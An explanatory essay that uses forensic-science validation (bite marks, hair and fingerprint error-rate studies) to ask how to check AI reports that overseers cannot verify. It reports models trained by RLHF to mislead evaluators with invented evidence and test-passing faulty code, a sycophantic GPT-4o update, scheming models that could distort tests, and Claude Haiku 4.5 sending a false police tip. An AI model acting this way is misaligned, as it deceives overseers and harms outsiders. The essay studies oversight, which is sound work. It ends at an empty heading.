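# Validating AI reports that humans cannot check: lessons from forensic science

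## Reports that the people relying on them cannot check

AI systems now produce many reports that the people relying on them cannot check. A model may describe what is happening inside another model, state whether that model has a hidden goal, or summarise more research papers than anyone could read. The overseer of such a report is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on it. The overseer lacks the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the report.

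Criminal courts have been in a similar position for about a century. A forensic examiner tells a jury that a fingerprint or a hair came from the defendant, and the jurors cannot make the comparison themselves. When scientists eventually tested the methods behind such testimony, some proved reliable, such as analysis of DNA from a single person, and others, such as bite-mark comparison, did not. That record shows which kinds of evidence distinguished the reliable methods from the unreliable ones, and much of it is relevant to AI reports.

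### An estimate built on a model's ratings

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post intended to show the public how much of the work of building AI systems is now done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported it on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that the AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

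IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It then had Claude study how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and had a separate Claude model assign levels of automation. The scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI devised, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The separate model rated more than 90% of the work at "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it at full autonomy.

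The 26% is therefore based on judgements that Claude models made about the work of Claude models. If an engineer solved the hard part of a problem in conversation and the records didn't show it, the first model would give Claude too much credit, and a grader relying on that model's account would repeat the mistake. The opposite error is just as easy to imagine. To learn how often either happens, someone would have to test the ratings on tasks for which direct observation had already established who did what.

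A reader outside the company cannot attempt this, because the records are private. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures like this one. The public would then depend on what the evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions can limit what the public sees. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, had extensive access to the company and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still cannot weigh the redacted evidence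 themselves.

### Cost, skill and access

The company can end that kind of secrecy by giving permission. But even an overseer who has every document may be unable to check a report, because checking costs too much, the overseer lacks the skill, or there is no independent way to establish the fact.

Some AI reports go unchecked because there are too many of them, as in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little direction. Each week, according to IT之家, an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity for further examination. A human reviewer gets the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. A person could read any of the others, but no team could read them all, so the company relies on the automated system's reports for most transcripts. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar problem in leading open-source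 AI projects, where code output has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

When an overseer could check any report but lacks the resources to check them all, they can check a random sample thoroughly and infer how the rest would fare. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to select pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, to find out whether they understand the work. If one piece in ten would fail such an audit, 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance that all 22 pass is 0.9^22, or about 10%. This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a failure when they see one.

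More time may not be enough to check a report if the overseer lacks the skill. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith imagines average workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judging new research in string theory. Giving them a month for each paper would not help much, since they could not tell a sound argument from a broken one. Carlsmith leaves open how far AI assistance can extend what human judges can evaluate, but finds it hard to see it working in this case. The overseer could hire a physicist, but would then need some reason to trust the physicist's report. Courts came to depend on forensic examiners in roughly this way.

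In other cases no expert can help, because nobody has another way to establish the fact. Suppose that a model refuses a request and, when its developers ask why, answers that it judged the request dangerous. The answer describes a cause inside a neural network, and the developers can read every number in that network without finding the reason recorded there. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, in a 2025 passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, observe that a model's behaviour cannot yet be understood from its code and its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Bodkin and colleagues therefore excuse researchers in their audits from explaining the root causes of what a model does. Checking a sample of such answers would not help, because the developers could not score any of them. They would have to create cases in which they already know the answer, for instance by training a hidden goal into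 a model and then asking another model to find it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematical proofs have none of these problems. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and every step of its proof in formal notation. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The overseer does not need to know whether the author is competent or honest, or how often the author has been wrong before. An AI system that produced a thousand faulty proofs for every good one would waste computing time, but the kernel would reject the faulty ones.

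People relying on the proof must still trust that the kernel is correct, and someone must read the formal theorem and its definitions to make sure they express the claim in question, because the checker also accepts valid proofs of the wrong statement. Checking the kernel and reading the theorem are usually far less work than following the proof, and neither requires trusting whoever wrote it.

Few reports can be checked by a formal rule. No such rule can calculate, from a month of Slack messages, what share of a project an AI led. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and much less optimistic about research they can evaluate only by thinking it over, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future. An overseer who cannot check an individual report has to examine the method that produced it, especially how often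 that method has been right when someone knew the answer.

### Judges, jurors and forensic examiners

Courts have had to ask the same question about forensic testimony. Typically, an examiner compares a mark from the crime scene with a sample from the suspect, looks for shared features, and decides whether the two are similar enough to declare a match. The jury hears the conclusion but cannot repeat the judgement. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), contrasts this with evidence that jurors can weigh for themselves. If police find half of a torn ransom note at the scene and the matching half in the defendant's home, jurors know from experience how unlikely a chance fit would be. But if an expert testifies that a certain part of the gene DYNC1H1 is precisely 174 nucleotides (DNA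 letters) long in two DNA samples, most jurors would not know whether to be impressed. They should not be, because more than 99.9% of people have a fragment of that size.

Jurors lack the skill to compare forensic marks themselves, and usually nobody in court saw who left the mark. A second examiner can offer another opinion, but the court cannot confirm who left it unless independent evidence, such as DNA, turns up later.

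People also tend to assume that somebody has already checked. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) found that nearly two-thirds of 322 Americans eligible for jury service believed all three false statements he showed them about forensic science. One was that scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in American courts. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors thought a qualified examiner would wrongly match two people's fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons. The FBI's studies suggested a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

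In American courts, judges screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, a technique had to have gained general acceptance in its field, so in practice judges deferred to the experts. The Supreme Court replaced that standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and told trial judges to decide for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid. The factors it listed were testing, peer review, the error rate, the standards that control the method's use, and acceptance among scientists. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as it stood in 2016, required testimony to be the product of "reliable principles and methods" and the expert to have "reliably applied" them to the case. Koehler calls *Daubert*'s guidance sensible but vague, because a judge with no scientific training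 must still decide when an error rate is low enough.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST tried to supply the missing scientific content, and its definitions are also useful outside the courtroom. Foundational validity is empirical proof that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same result again, and reproducible if different examiners reach the same result on the same samples. Accuracy requires examiners to be right both about pairs that share a source and about pairs that do not. Validity as applied requires that the examiner used the valid method competently in the case at hand and stated the result correctly. A DNA laboratory that swaps two tubes gets a wrong answer even though its method is sound. A similar failure would occur if an operator gave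 a well-tested AI monitor only half of the transcript it was supposed to judge.

Accuracy has to be reported in numbers because a declared match means little without them. Two figures that PCAST uses as illustrations are a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that a method declares a match for 90% of the pairs that share a source, and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly declares a match for 5% of the pairs that do not. With these figures, a declared match is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely when the source is the same as when it is different. If the other evidence put the odds that the suspect left the mark at 1 to 100, the match raises them to 18 to 100, which is a probability of about 15%. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the same testimony would raise the probability to 90%. A jury that does not know the false positive rate cannot tell these situations apart, however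 confident the examiner is.

How researchers should measure accuracy depends on whether a method is objective or subjective. PCAST calls a method objective if its procedures are defined in enough standardised, quantifiable detail that a machine, or a person exercising little or no judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can then test each step separately: picking out the features, comparing them, and applying the rule for declaring a match. A subjective method leaves important steps to human judgement. Examiners may differ in which features they notice, how much weight they give each one, and how much similarity they require before declaring a match. Nobody has written these steps down, so researchers cannot test them separately. PCAST therefore treats the whole procedure as a "black box" inside the examiner's head. Researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples whose source the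 researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST does not accept experience, certification or agreement among practitioners as a substitute for this test.

A language model that rates or summarises evidence is hard to place in this scheme. Koehler describes a judgement as subjective when a person, rather than a machine or computer program, makes the key determinations. On that wording, Claude's ratings of Anthropic's research would count as objective. PCAST's reasoning suggests they would be subjective, because nobody has specified in measurable terms how the model should get from work records to the verdict "AI leads". The model's steps are as hard to test separately as an examiner's, so the natural starting point is to test its answers as a whole.

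The comparison with forensic examiners is imperfect. An examiner answers one narrow question repeatedly, which gives an error rate a clear meaning, whereas an AI system may write an open-ended report on a subject it has never handled before. AI is much easier to test, because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. But developers also replace their models often, so last year's error rate may be for a system that nobody uses any more. The most serious difference is that an AI system might deliberately undermine the test. Carlsmith notes that models that scheme, meaning that they deceive their developers to gain power, could deliberately distort the evidence about how they will behave elsewhere. Overseers would then need a higher standard of proof than the one PCAST set for examiners, whose errors it traces mainly to bias, inconsistency and overconfidence.

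### Scalable oversight

AI researchers have worked on part of this problem through scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to train AI systems well with limited human attention, which is mostly a concern about how much human time supervision takes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the relevant skills. Proposed methods include having one model criticise another's work, or having two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production. Any of these methods would still leave the overseer with a verdict they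 cannot confirm directly, much as a jury cannot confirm an examiner's match, so both need other evidence to justify relying on what they are told.

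## Expert confidence and errors discovered afterwards

For much of the twentieth century, the main evidence American courts had that a forensic method worked was its practitioners' assurance. Examiners described their training and the hundreds of cases they had worked on, and told the jury how certain they were. Lawyers and scientists later reopened old cases and found mistakes, which provided another kind of evidence about the methods. Courts admitted bite-mark comparison largely because experts vouched for it, and reopened cases have since helped to discredit it.

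### Bite marks

A forensic dentist, or odontologist, who compares bite marks first decides whether human teeth made the injury on a victim's skin. The dentist then compares the injury's shape with a cast of the suspect's teeth, often by laying a tracing of the biting edges over a photograph of the wound. This can identify a biter only if people's front teeth differ enough to tell one person from another and skin records those differences accurately.

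*People v. Marx* (1975) was one of the decisions that opened American courts to bite-mark comparison. A California appeals court upheld a conviction that relied partly on a bite on the victim's nose, while conceding that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. It reasoned that jurors could look at the casts and photographs and judge the fit for themselves. Jurors could do that, but they had no way of knowing how many other people's teeth would also have fitted the wound. Later courts cited the decision as a precedent, even for marks much fainter than the deep one in that case.

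The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, reviewed the evidence for both premises. Its draft review, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), drew on more than 400 sources and found support for neither. It also found no good evidence for a third premise, that examiners can accurately interpret whatever the skin does record. NIST finalised the review in 2023 with minor updates.

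Doubts that teeth are unique go back to 1960, when the British dentist Ron Fearnhead matched bite marks in foods such as cheese and apples to the correct dental casts. He then found an unrelated cast that fitted the marks just as well. In 1984 Rawson and colleagues seemed to answer him when they calculated from 397 bite records that the lower teeth alone could take about 6 trillion combinations of positions. But some of those combinations can still be common, because some positions are much more common than others and a crowded jaw shifts several teeth together. Bush and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2011 and found similar sets of teeth among 344 casts more often than Rawson's findings had suggested.

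The evidence for the second premise was weaker. Lewis and Marroquin (2015) pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions, then measured the marks. The apparent width of individual teeth was off by as much as 53.8%, and the distortion varied across the mark, so an examiner could not correct for it by resizing the photograph. Another group bit the skin of cadavers repeatedly with a single set of teeth and found that no two marks looked the same. Unlike cadavers, living victims also move, swell, bruise and heal.

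Bite-mark analysts often disagreed about basic features of the injuries they examined. Freeman and Pretty (2015) showed 39 analysts photographs from 100 cases and asked whether there was enough information to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct arches and tooth marks. At least 90% of the analysts agreed on all three questions in only 8% of the cases. In a British study the following year, odontologists sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers when they looked at the same injuries again after eight weeks. Both experiments could reveal errors without the ground truth, because when two answers about the same injury conflict, at least one is wrong. Widespread disagreement therefore rules out high accuracy. Agreement would have been much weaker evidence of accuracy, because examiners can share a mistake.

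Forensic dentists objected to the review in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published through the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They accused NIST of misusing terms, generalising too broadly and failing to ask a range of odontologists about its main conclusions. Sauerwein and colleagues acknowledge that the NIST team included no odontologist, although odontologists with differing views attended the workshop that informed the review. More expertise on the team might have improved the wording, but it would not have supplied the missing experiments, which researchers, including some within the field, had been asking for since 1960.

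The profession had already retreated from its strongest claims. The 2018 guidelines of the American Board of Forensic Odontology do not allow an examiner to declare a "match". The examiner may say only that the suspect is excluded, that the suspect is not excluded, or that the result is inconclusive. But a jury still needs to know how many other people the examiner would have failed to exclude, and nobody has the data to answer that.

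### The Jimmie Duncan case

In December 1993 Jimmie "Chris" Duncan was looking after his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux, in West Monroe, Louisiana. He told police he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and come back to find her face down in the water. According to the news organisation ProPublica, police first booked him for negligent homicide. Prosecutors raised the charge to first-degree murder after the pathologist Steven Hayne and the dentist Michael West examined the girl's body and reported bite marks and signs of sexual assault. West matched the marks to Duncan's teeth. A jury convicted Duncan in 1998 and sentenced him to death.

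A video of West's examination already existed, but the jury never saw it. It shows him pressing a mould of Duncan's teeth into the girl's body and dragging it across her skin, apparently creating marks where there had been none. West has said that he was using a "direct comparison" technique. Duncan's later lawyers found other problems with the prosecution's case. A jailhouse informant withdrew his claim that Duncan had confessed, and an expert testified that the girl had drowned by accident.

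Judge Alvin Sharp threw out Duncan's conviction in April 2025, and the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld his decision on 29 June 2026. Justice Cade Cole wrote that the new evidence had "undermined the core factual premises on which the state depended". The court held it much more probable than not that no rational juror who knew of the new evidence would have convicted Duncan of first-degree murder, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks capital cases. Chief Justice John Weimer compared the bite-mark evidence to the water tests once used on suspected witches.

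The prosecutor's office has until June 2027 to decide whether to retry Duncan, according to *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, 2026), so the Death Penalty Information Center does not yet count him as exonerated. The district attorney, Steve Tew, argues that he does not need the bite marks, because Duncan was alone with the child. That places Duncan in the home, but it does not show that anyone killed her. In October, *After Finding a Man on Death Row Innocent* (French, 2026) reported that Tew, citing new evidence, was demanding DNA from Duncan and from the girl's mother, who believes Duncan is innocent.

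Duncan's case involved failures of both foundational validity and validity as applied. Nobody had shown that bite-mark comparison worked, and the video suggests that West would have ruined the evidence even if the method were sound. We can therefore learn little from the case about how often a more careful dentist would be wrong. Nine other prisoners, three of them on death row, had already gone free after convictions based partly on inaccurate evidence from West and Hayne. Lawyers had strong reasons to reopen those cases, and nobody knows how many of the pair's other cases contain similar errors.

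### Experience without feedback

West himself eventually lost faith in bite-mark analysis, and said in a 2011 deposition reported by ProPublica that it was not reliable enough to use in court. He reached that view long after he began testifying, and the work itself would have given him little reason to doubt the method sooner.

Practice makes people more accurate when they learn whether each judgement was right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day. Bite-mark examiners usually got no such feedback, because nobody ever established who had made the mark. Police had less need for an examiner's opinion when they already had conclusive independent proof.

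Examiners learned the verdict, which was easy to mistake for confirmation. But if a jury convicts because it believes the examiner, the verdict is not a check on the examiner's work. A guilty plea is little better if the defendant pleaded guilty because the forensic evidence looked unbeatable. Over a career, an examiner could therefore become much better at explaining conclusions to juries without becoming any more accurate. Cross-examination seldom exposed errors, because the opposing lawyer did not know the right answer either.

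An examiner can make many errors and still have a clean record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner declares 1,000 matches over a career and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. If later evidence exposes one error in every hundred, the expected number of exposed errors is 0.5, and the examiner will probably retire without hearing of any. The examiner could then truthfully tell a jury that in 1,000 cases nobody had ever proved them wrong. An examiner who made no errors could say the same, which is why PCAST would not accept experience in place of testing.

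### Hair comparison

Microscopic hair comparison also lacked feedback until DNA analysis made it possible to check examiners' conclusions. An FBI examiner would compare a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as colour and pigment, and decide whether the two were distinguishable. By the late 1990s the laboratory could also extract mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, from hairs that had no root. In 2002, according to PCAST, FBI scientists used it to re-examine 170 hair comparisons from the agency's casework. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of these comparisons, but the DNA showed that in 9 of the 80 (11%) the hairs came from different people.

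The true number of wrong matches could be higher, because the test reveals a wrong match only when the two hairs have different mitochondrial DNA. Relatives on the mother's side share the same mitochondrial DNA, as do some unrelated people, so two hairs with the same mitochondrial DNA could still have come from different people.

The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the share of pairs of hairs from different people that examiners wrongly matched (the false positive rate), and the two can differ widely. Suppose examiners recognise every true match and wrongly match 20% of hairs from different people. If 90 of 100 suspects left the hair, the examiners will declare 92 matches, of which 2, or about 2%, are wrong. If only 50 left it, they will declare 60 matches, of which 10, or about 17%, are wrong. The examiners are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second, more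 of the suspects did not leave the hair.

The FBI and the Department of Justice later began reviewing what FBI hair examiners had said in court in thousands of old cases. The first results, released in 2015, showed that examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the reviewed trials where prosecutors used their testimony against the defendant.

The reviewers read transcripts and did not re-examine the hairs, so the 95% figure is not the share of matches that were wrong. An examiner who had correctly linked a hair to the defendant would still fail the review by overstating what the match proved. Reviewers looked for three kinds of invalid statement. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant. Others gave a probability for the match, although no data supported one. A third group vouched for a match by citing how many hairs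 they had compared over their careers and how rarely they had failed to tell two people apart, as though this experience were a measured error rate.

### Bullet lead

The FBI began measuring the trace elements in bullets in the 1960s. If a bullet from a victim and bullets from a suspect's home had the same composition, an examiner might testify that they came from the same batch, or even the same box. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the method at the FBI's request. It reported in 2004 that the laboratory measured the elements reliably but that examiners drew unsound conclusions from the measurements. A single source of lead with a uniform composition could yield between about 12,000 and 35 million small-calibre bullets, and nobody had good data on how manufacturers distributed them. Two bullets could therefore match even if they came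 from different boxes bought by different people. The FBI abandoned the technique in 2005.

The committee found this mistake by comparing what examiners were telling juries with what was known about how bullets are made. The testimony claimed more than that knowledge supported. The committee did not need a reopened case to see this, and a laboratory could not have discovered it by repeating its measurements, however good the results.

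Reviews of past cases can show that a method makes errors, and what kind, but they usually cannot give an error rate, because the cases that people reopen are not a fair sample. Better laboratory work cannot remove this limitation. DNA can correct an old conviction only if the offender left some and someone kept it, and lawyers put most of their effort into cases with long sentences. An innocent man who served six months because of a wrong hair match probably never had his case reviewed. For the same reason, a method may have no known errors because it is accurate or because nobody has been able to check it.

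### AI answers that people find convincing

Developers often train language models on feedback that resembles a jury's verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to score highly. Raters reward the answers they believe are good, so if they cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training can reward both equally.

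Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice, using two tasks where they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. They recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who were experienced programmers. These participants judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers ten.

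After the model was trained, evaluators approved more of its answers, but the answers were barely more correct. The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' overall error rate | False positive rate |
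|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the first task with the first reward, evaluators judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless.

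Training made the models' errors harder to see. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read but tended to pass the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the feedback caused the problem and that RLHF does not inevitably produce it.

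The models were small and are now long out of date, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. The programming reward also only approximated human approval. A program earned it by passing the two simplest available tests, because the researchers had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The experiment shows that training for approval can make people worse at spotting errors, but an overseer cannot use its percentages to estimate how often a current model will mislead them.

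In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before release, the new version had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The testers were right, so an expert's impression can be worth investigating even when nobody has measured how reliable it is.

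*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied models trained or instructed to persuade. Across 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Most developers do not deliberately train models to persuade, but the result shows that readers cannot take an AI report's persuasiveness as a sign of its accuracy, just as jurors cannot take a forensic examiner's confidence as a sign that the examiner is right.

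### An expert audit of an AI scientist

People can also check AI reports afterwards, and more systematically than courts reviewed old convictions. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then writes a report of its findings. Every statement in the report cites a paper or the code behind it, so readers can trace any of them, though few would have time to trace them all.

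In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports by the AI system of the same name. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements drawn from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for statements that interpreted or combined findings.

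Kosmos was therefore least reliable in the statements a busy reader would probably care about most. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noticed that it often overstated its claims. Similarly, in bullet-lead analysis the measurements were sound but the conclusions went beyond them. A reader who applied Kosmos's overall accuracy of 79.4% to an interpretive statement would trust that statement too much.

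The experts judged correct and incorrect statements alike, so the audit produced an actual error rate, which a list of mistakes discovered by chance could not provide. The rate is rough because there were only 19 interpretive statements. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 77%. The developer ran the audit and chose the three reports, describing them as representative. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again, so the experts sometimes judged a clearer statement than the one in the report. An expert's own analysis could also be wrong.

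The audit also did not test whether Kosmos had left out something important. A report could contain only accurate statements and still mislead if the system had run the wrong analyses, which the researchers acknowledge they did not assess. They asked seven academic groups how long the work would have taken them, and the average answer was about six months. These estimates are useful information about effort, but they do not show that the findings were correct. Each line of findings in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at the audited error rate about five would be wrong, and the reader would not know which.

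### A false tip to the police

Other AI errors are found only because somebody looks for them later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes occasions when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay that the police called unacceptable, as Fortune reported in October.

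A detective who opened the tip could not have told from a short message about an old murder whether the sender had seen something, was guessing, or was a language model in the middle of a test. The tip was marked as spam, so the mistake probably did little damage. A more plausible tip might have led the police to investigate an innocent person, and they would have had no particular reason to suspect that an AI system had written it.

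The incident shows that a model can send a false report to people outside the company without its developer noticing for weeks, but not how often that happens. Working out a rate would require knowing how many times Claude had access to live websites and how many false submissions the investigation missed. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

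## Testing fingerprint examiners on prints whose source is known

Researchers can measure an error rate by testing examiners on prints whose source is known, but not from mistakes that come to light by chance. Fingerprint examiners worked for about a century without such a test. PCAST quotes a 1984 Department of Justice publication that called fingerprinting "infallible", and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. In 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. After this mistake, an FBI committee reviewed the science behind fingerprint comparison and recommended testing how well examiners performed.

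### The FBI study

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners. The researchers, from the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis, needed latent prints, which people leave unintentionally and which are often smudged or incomplete, and exemplars, which are clearer prints that police take from a known person.

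The researchers used 356 latent prints from 21 people and knew which finger had left each one. They made 520 pairs of a latent print and an exemplar from the same finger, and 224 pairs of a latent print and an exemplar from a different person. Two random fingerprints are usually easy to tell apart, so the researchers made the different-source pairs harder. They searched the FBI's database of 58 million people for the latent prints and chose from the closest wrong candidates, much as a police search would.

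They then recruited 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Software assigned each examiner about 100 of the 744 pairs at random. The examiner first decided whether the latent print had enough detail to compare. If it did, the examiner compared it with the exemplar and reported an identification (same source), an exclusion (different sources) or an inconclusive result. Examiners had several weeks to finish but could not return to an earlier pair.

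Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They made far more errors when the prints came from the same source, wrongly excluding it in 7.5% of comparisons. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the profession's culture, in which a false identification is the more serious mistake.

In the test, about 85% of examiners wrongly ruled out the true source of a print at least once, although 65% said they were not aware of ever having done so since their training. Examiners with longer careers were not significantly more accurate.

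Bite-mark examiners did much worse on similar tests. PCAST describes two experiments in which researchers made bite marks in pig skin with known sets of teeth. Board-certified examiners wrongly matched about one in six of the marks or comparisons for which a false match was possible. Their false-match rate was roughly a hundred times that of fingerprint examiners, although both groups had been equally willing to vouch for their methods in court.

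### From six errors to an upper bound

PCAST left 455 inconclusive answers out of its calculation, because the evidence against a defendant is normally a definite conclusion. That left six errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604. But the same examiners could easily have made three errors or ten on another set of prints, so PCAST also calculated how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

The calculation looks for the rate p at which six or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

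Σ (k = 0 to 6) C(3628, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(3628 − k) = 0.05

Each term is the probability of exactly k errors, and C(3628, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons are errors. The solution is about 0.33%, or 1 in 306. At that rate, the study would have produced about 12 errors on average, and six or fewer would have been fairly unlikely. PCAST recommends giving juries this upper bound because understating the false positive rate is the greater danger.

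The formula is simpler when a test produces no errors at all. The probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs a run so long that a system with that error rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives an approximate upper bound on the error rate, so a perfect score on 100 questions supports a bound of only about 3%. If the tester sees one error, the number of trials needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim rises to about 4,740.

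Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. The FBI comparisons were not fully independent. One examiner made two of the six false identifications, and two of the six involved the same latent print. The true rate could therefore exceed 1 in 306 more easily than the formula implies. The bound also accounts only for chance variation within the experiment. *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate*, a 2016 commentary on PCAST's figures, calls the step from the experiments to real casework a larger source of uncertainty.

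### Testing the same examiners again

Foundational validity requires answers to be repeatable and reproducible as well as accurate. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 of the original participants 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them that they had seen the prints before.

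When retested on the same pairs of prints, examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the answers that changed became inconclusive. They repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, which suggests that some pairs were consistently misleading. They repeated none of the four false identifications that the researchers could retest, but with so few cases, the true chance of repeating one could be as high as 53%.

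Examiners often reached different decisions on the same pair of prints. In the 2011 test, those who judged the latent print good enough for an identification were unanimous on 48% of the same-source pairs and 33% of the different-source pairs. They rarely contradicted each other about who had left a print. More often, one examiner reached a conclusion and another thought that the prints did not justify one. In 23% of all decisions on same-source pairs, the examiner did not make an identification that at least one other participant had made correctly.

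### The Miami-Dade study

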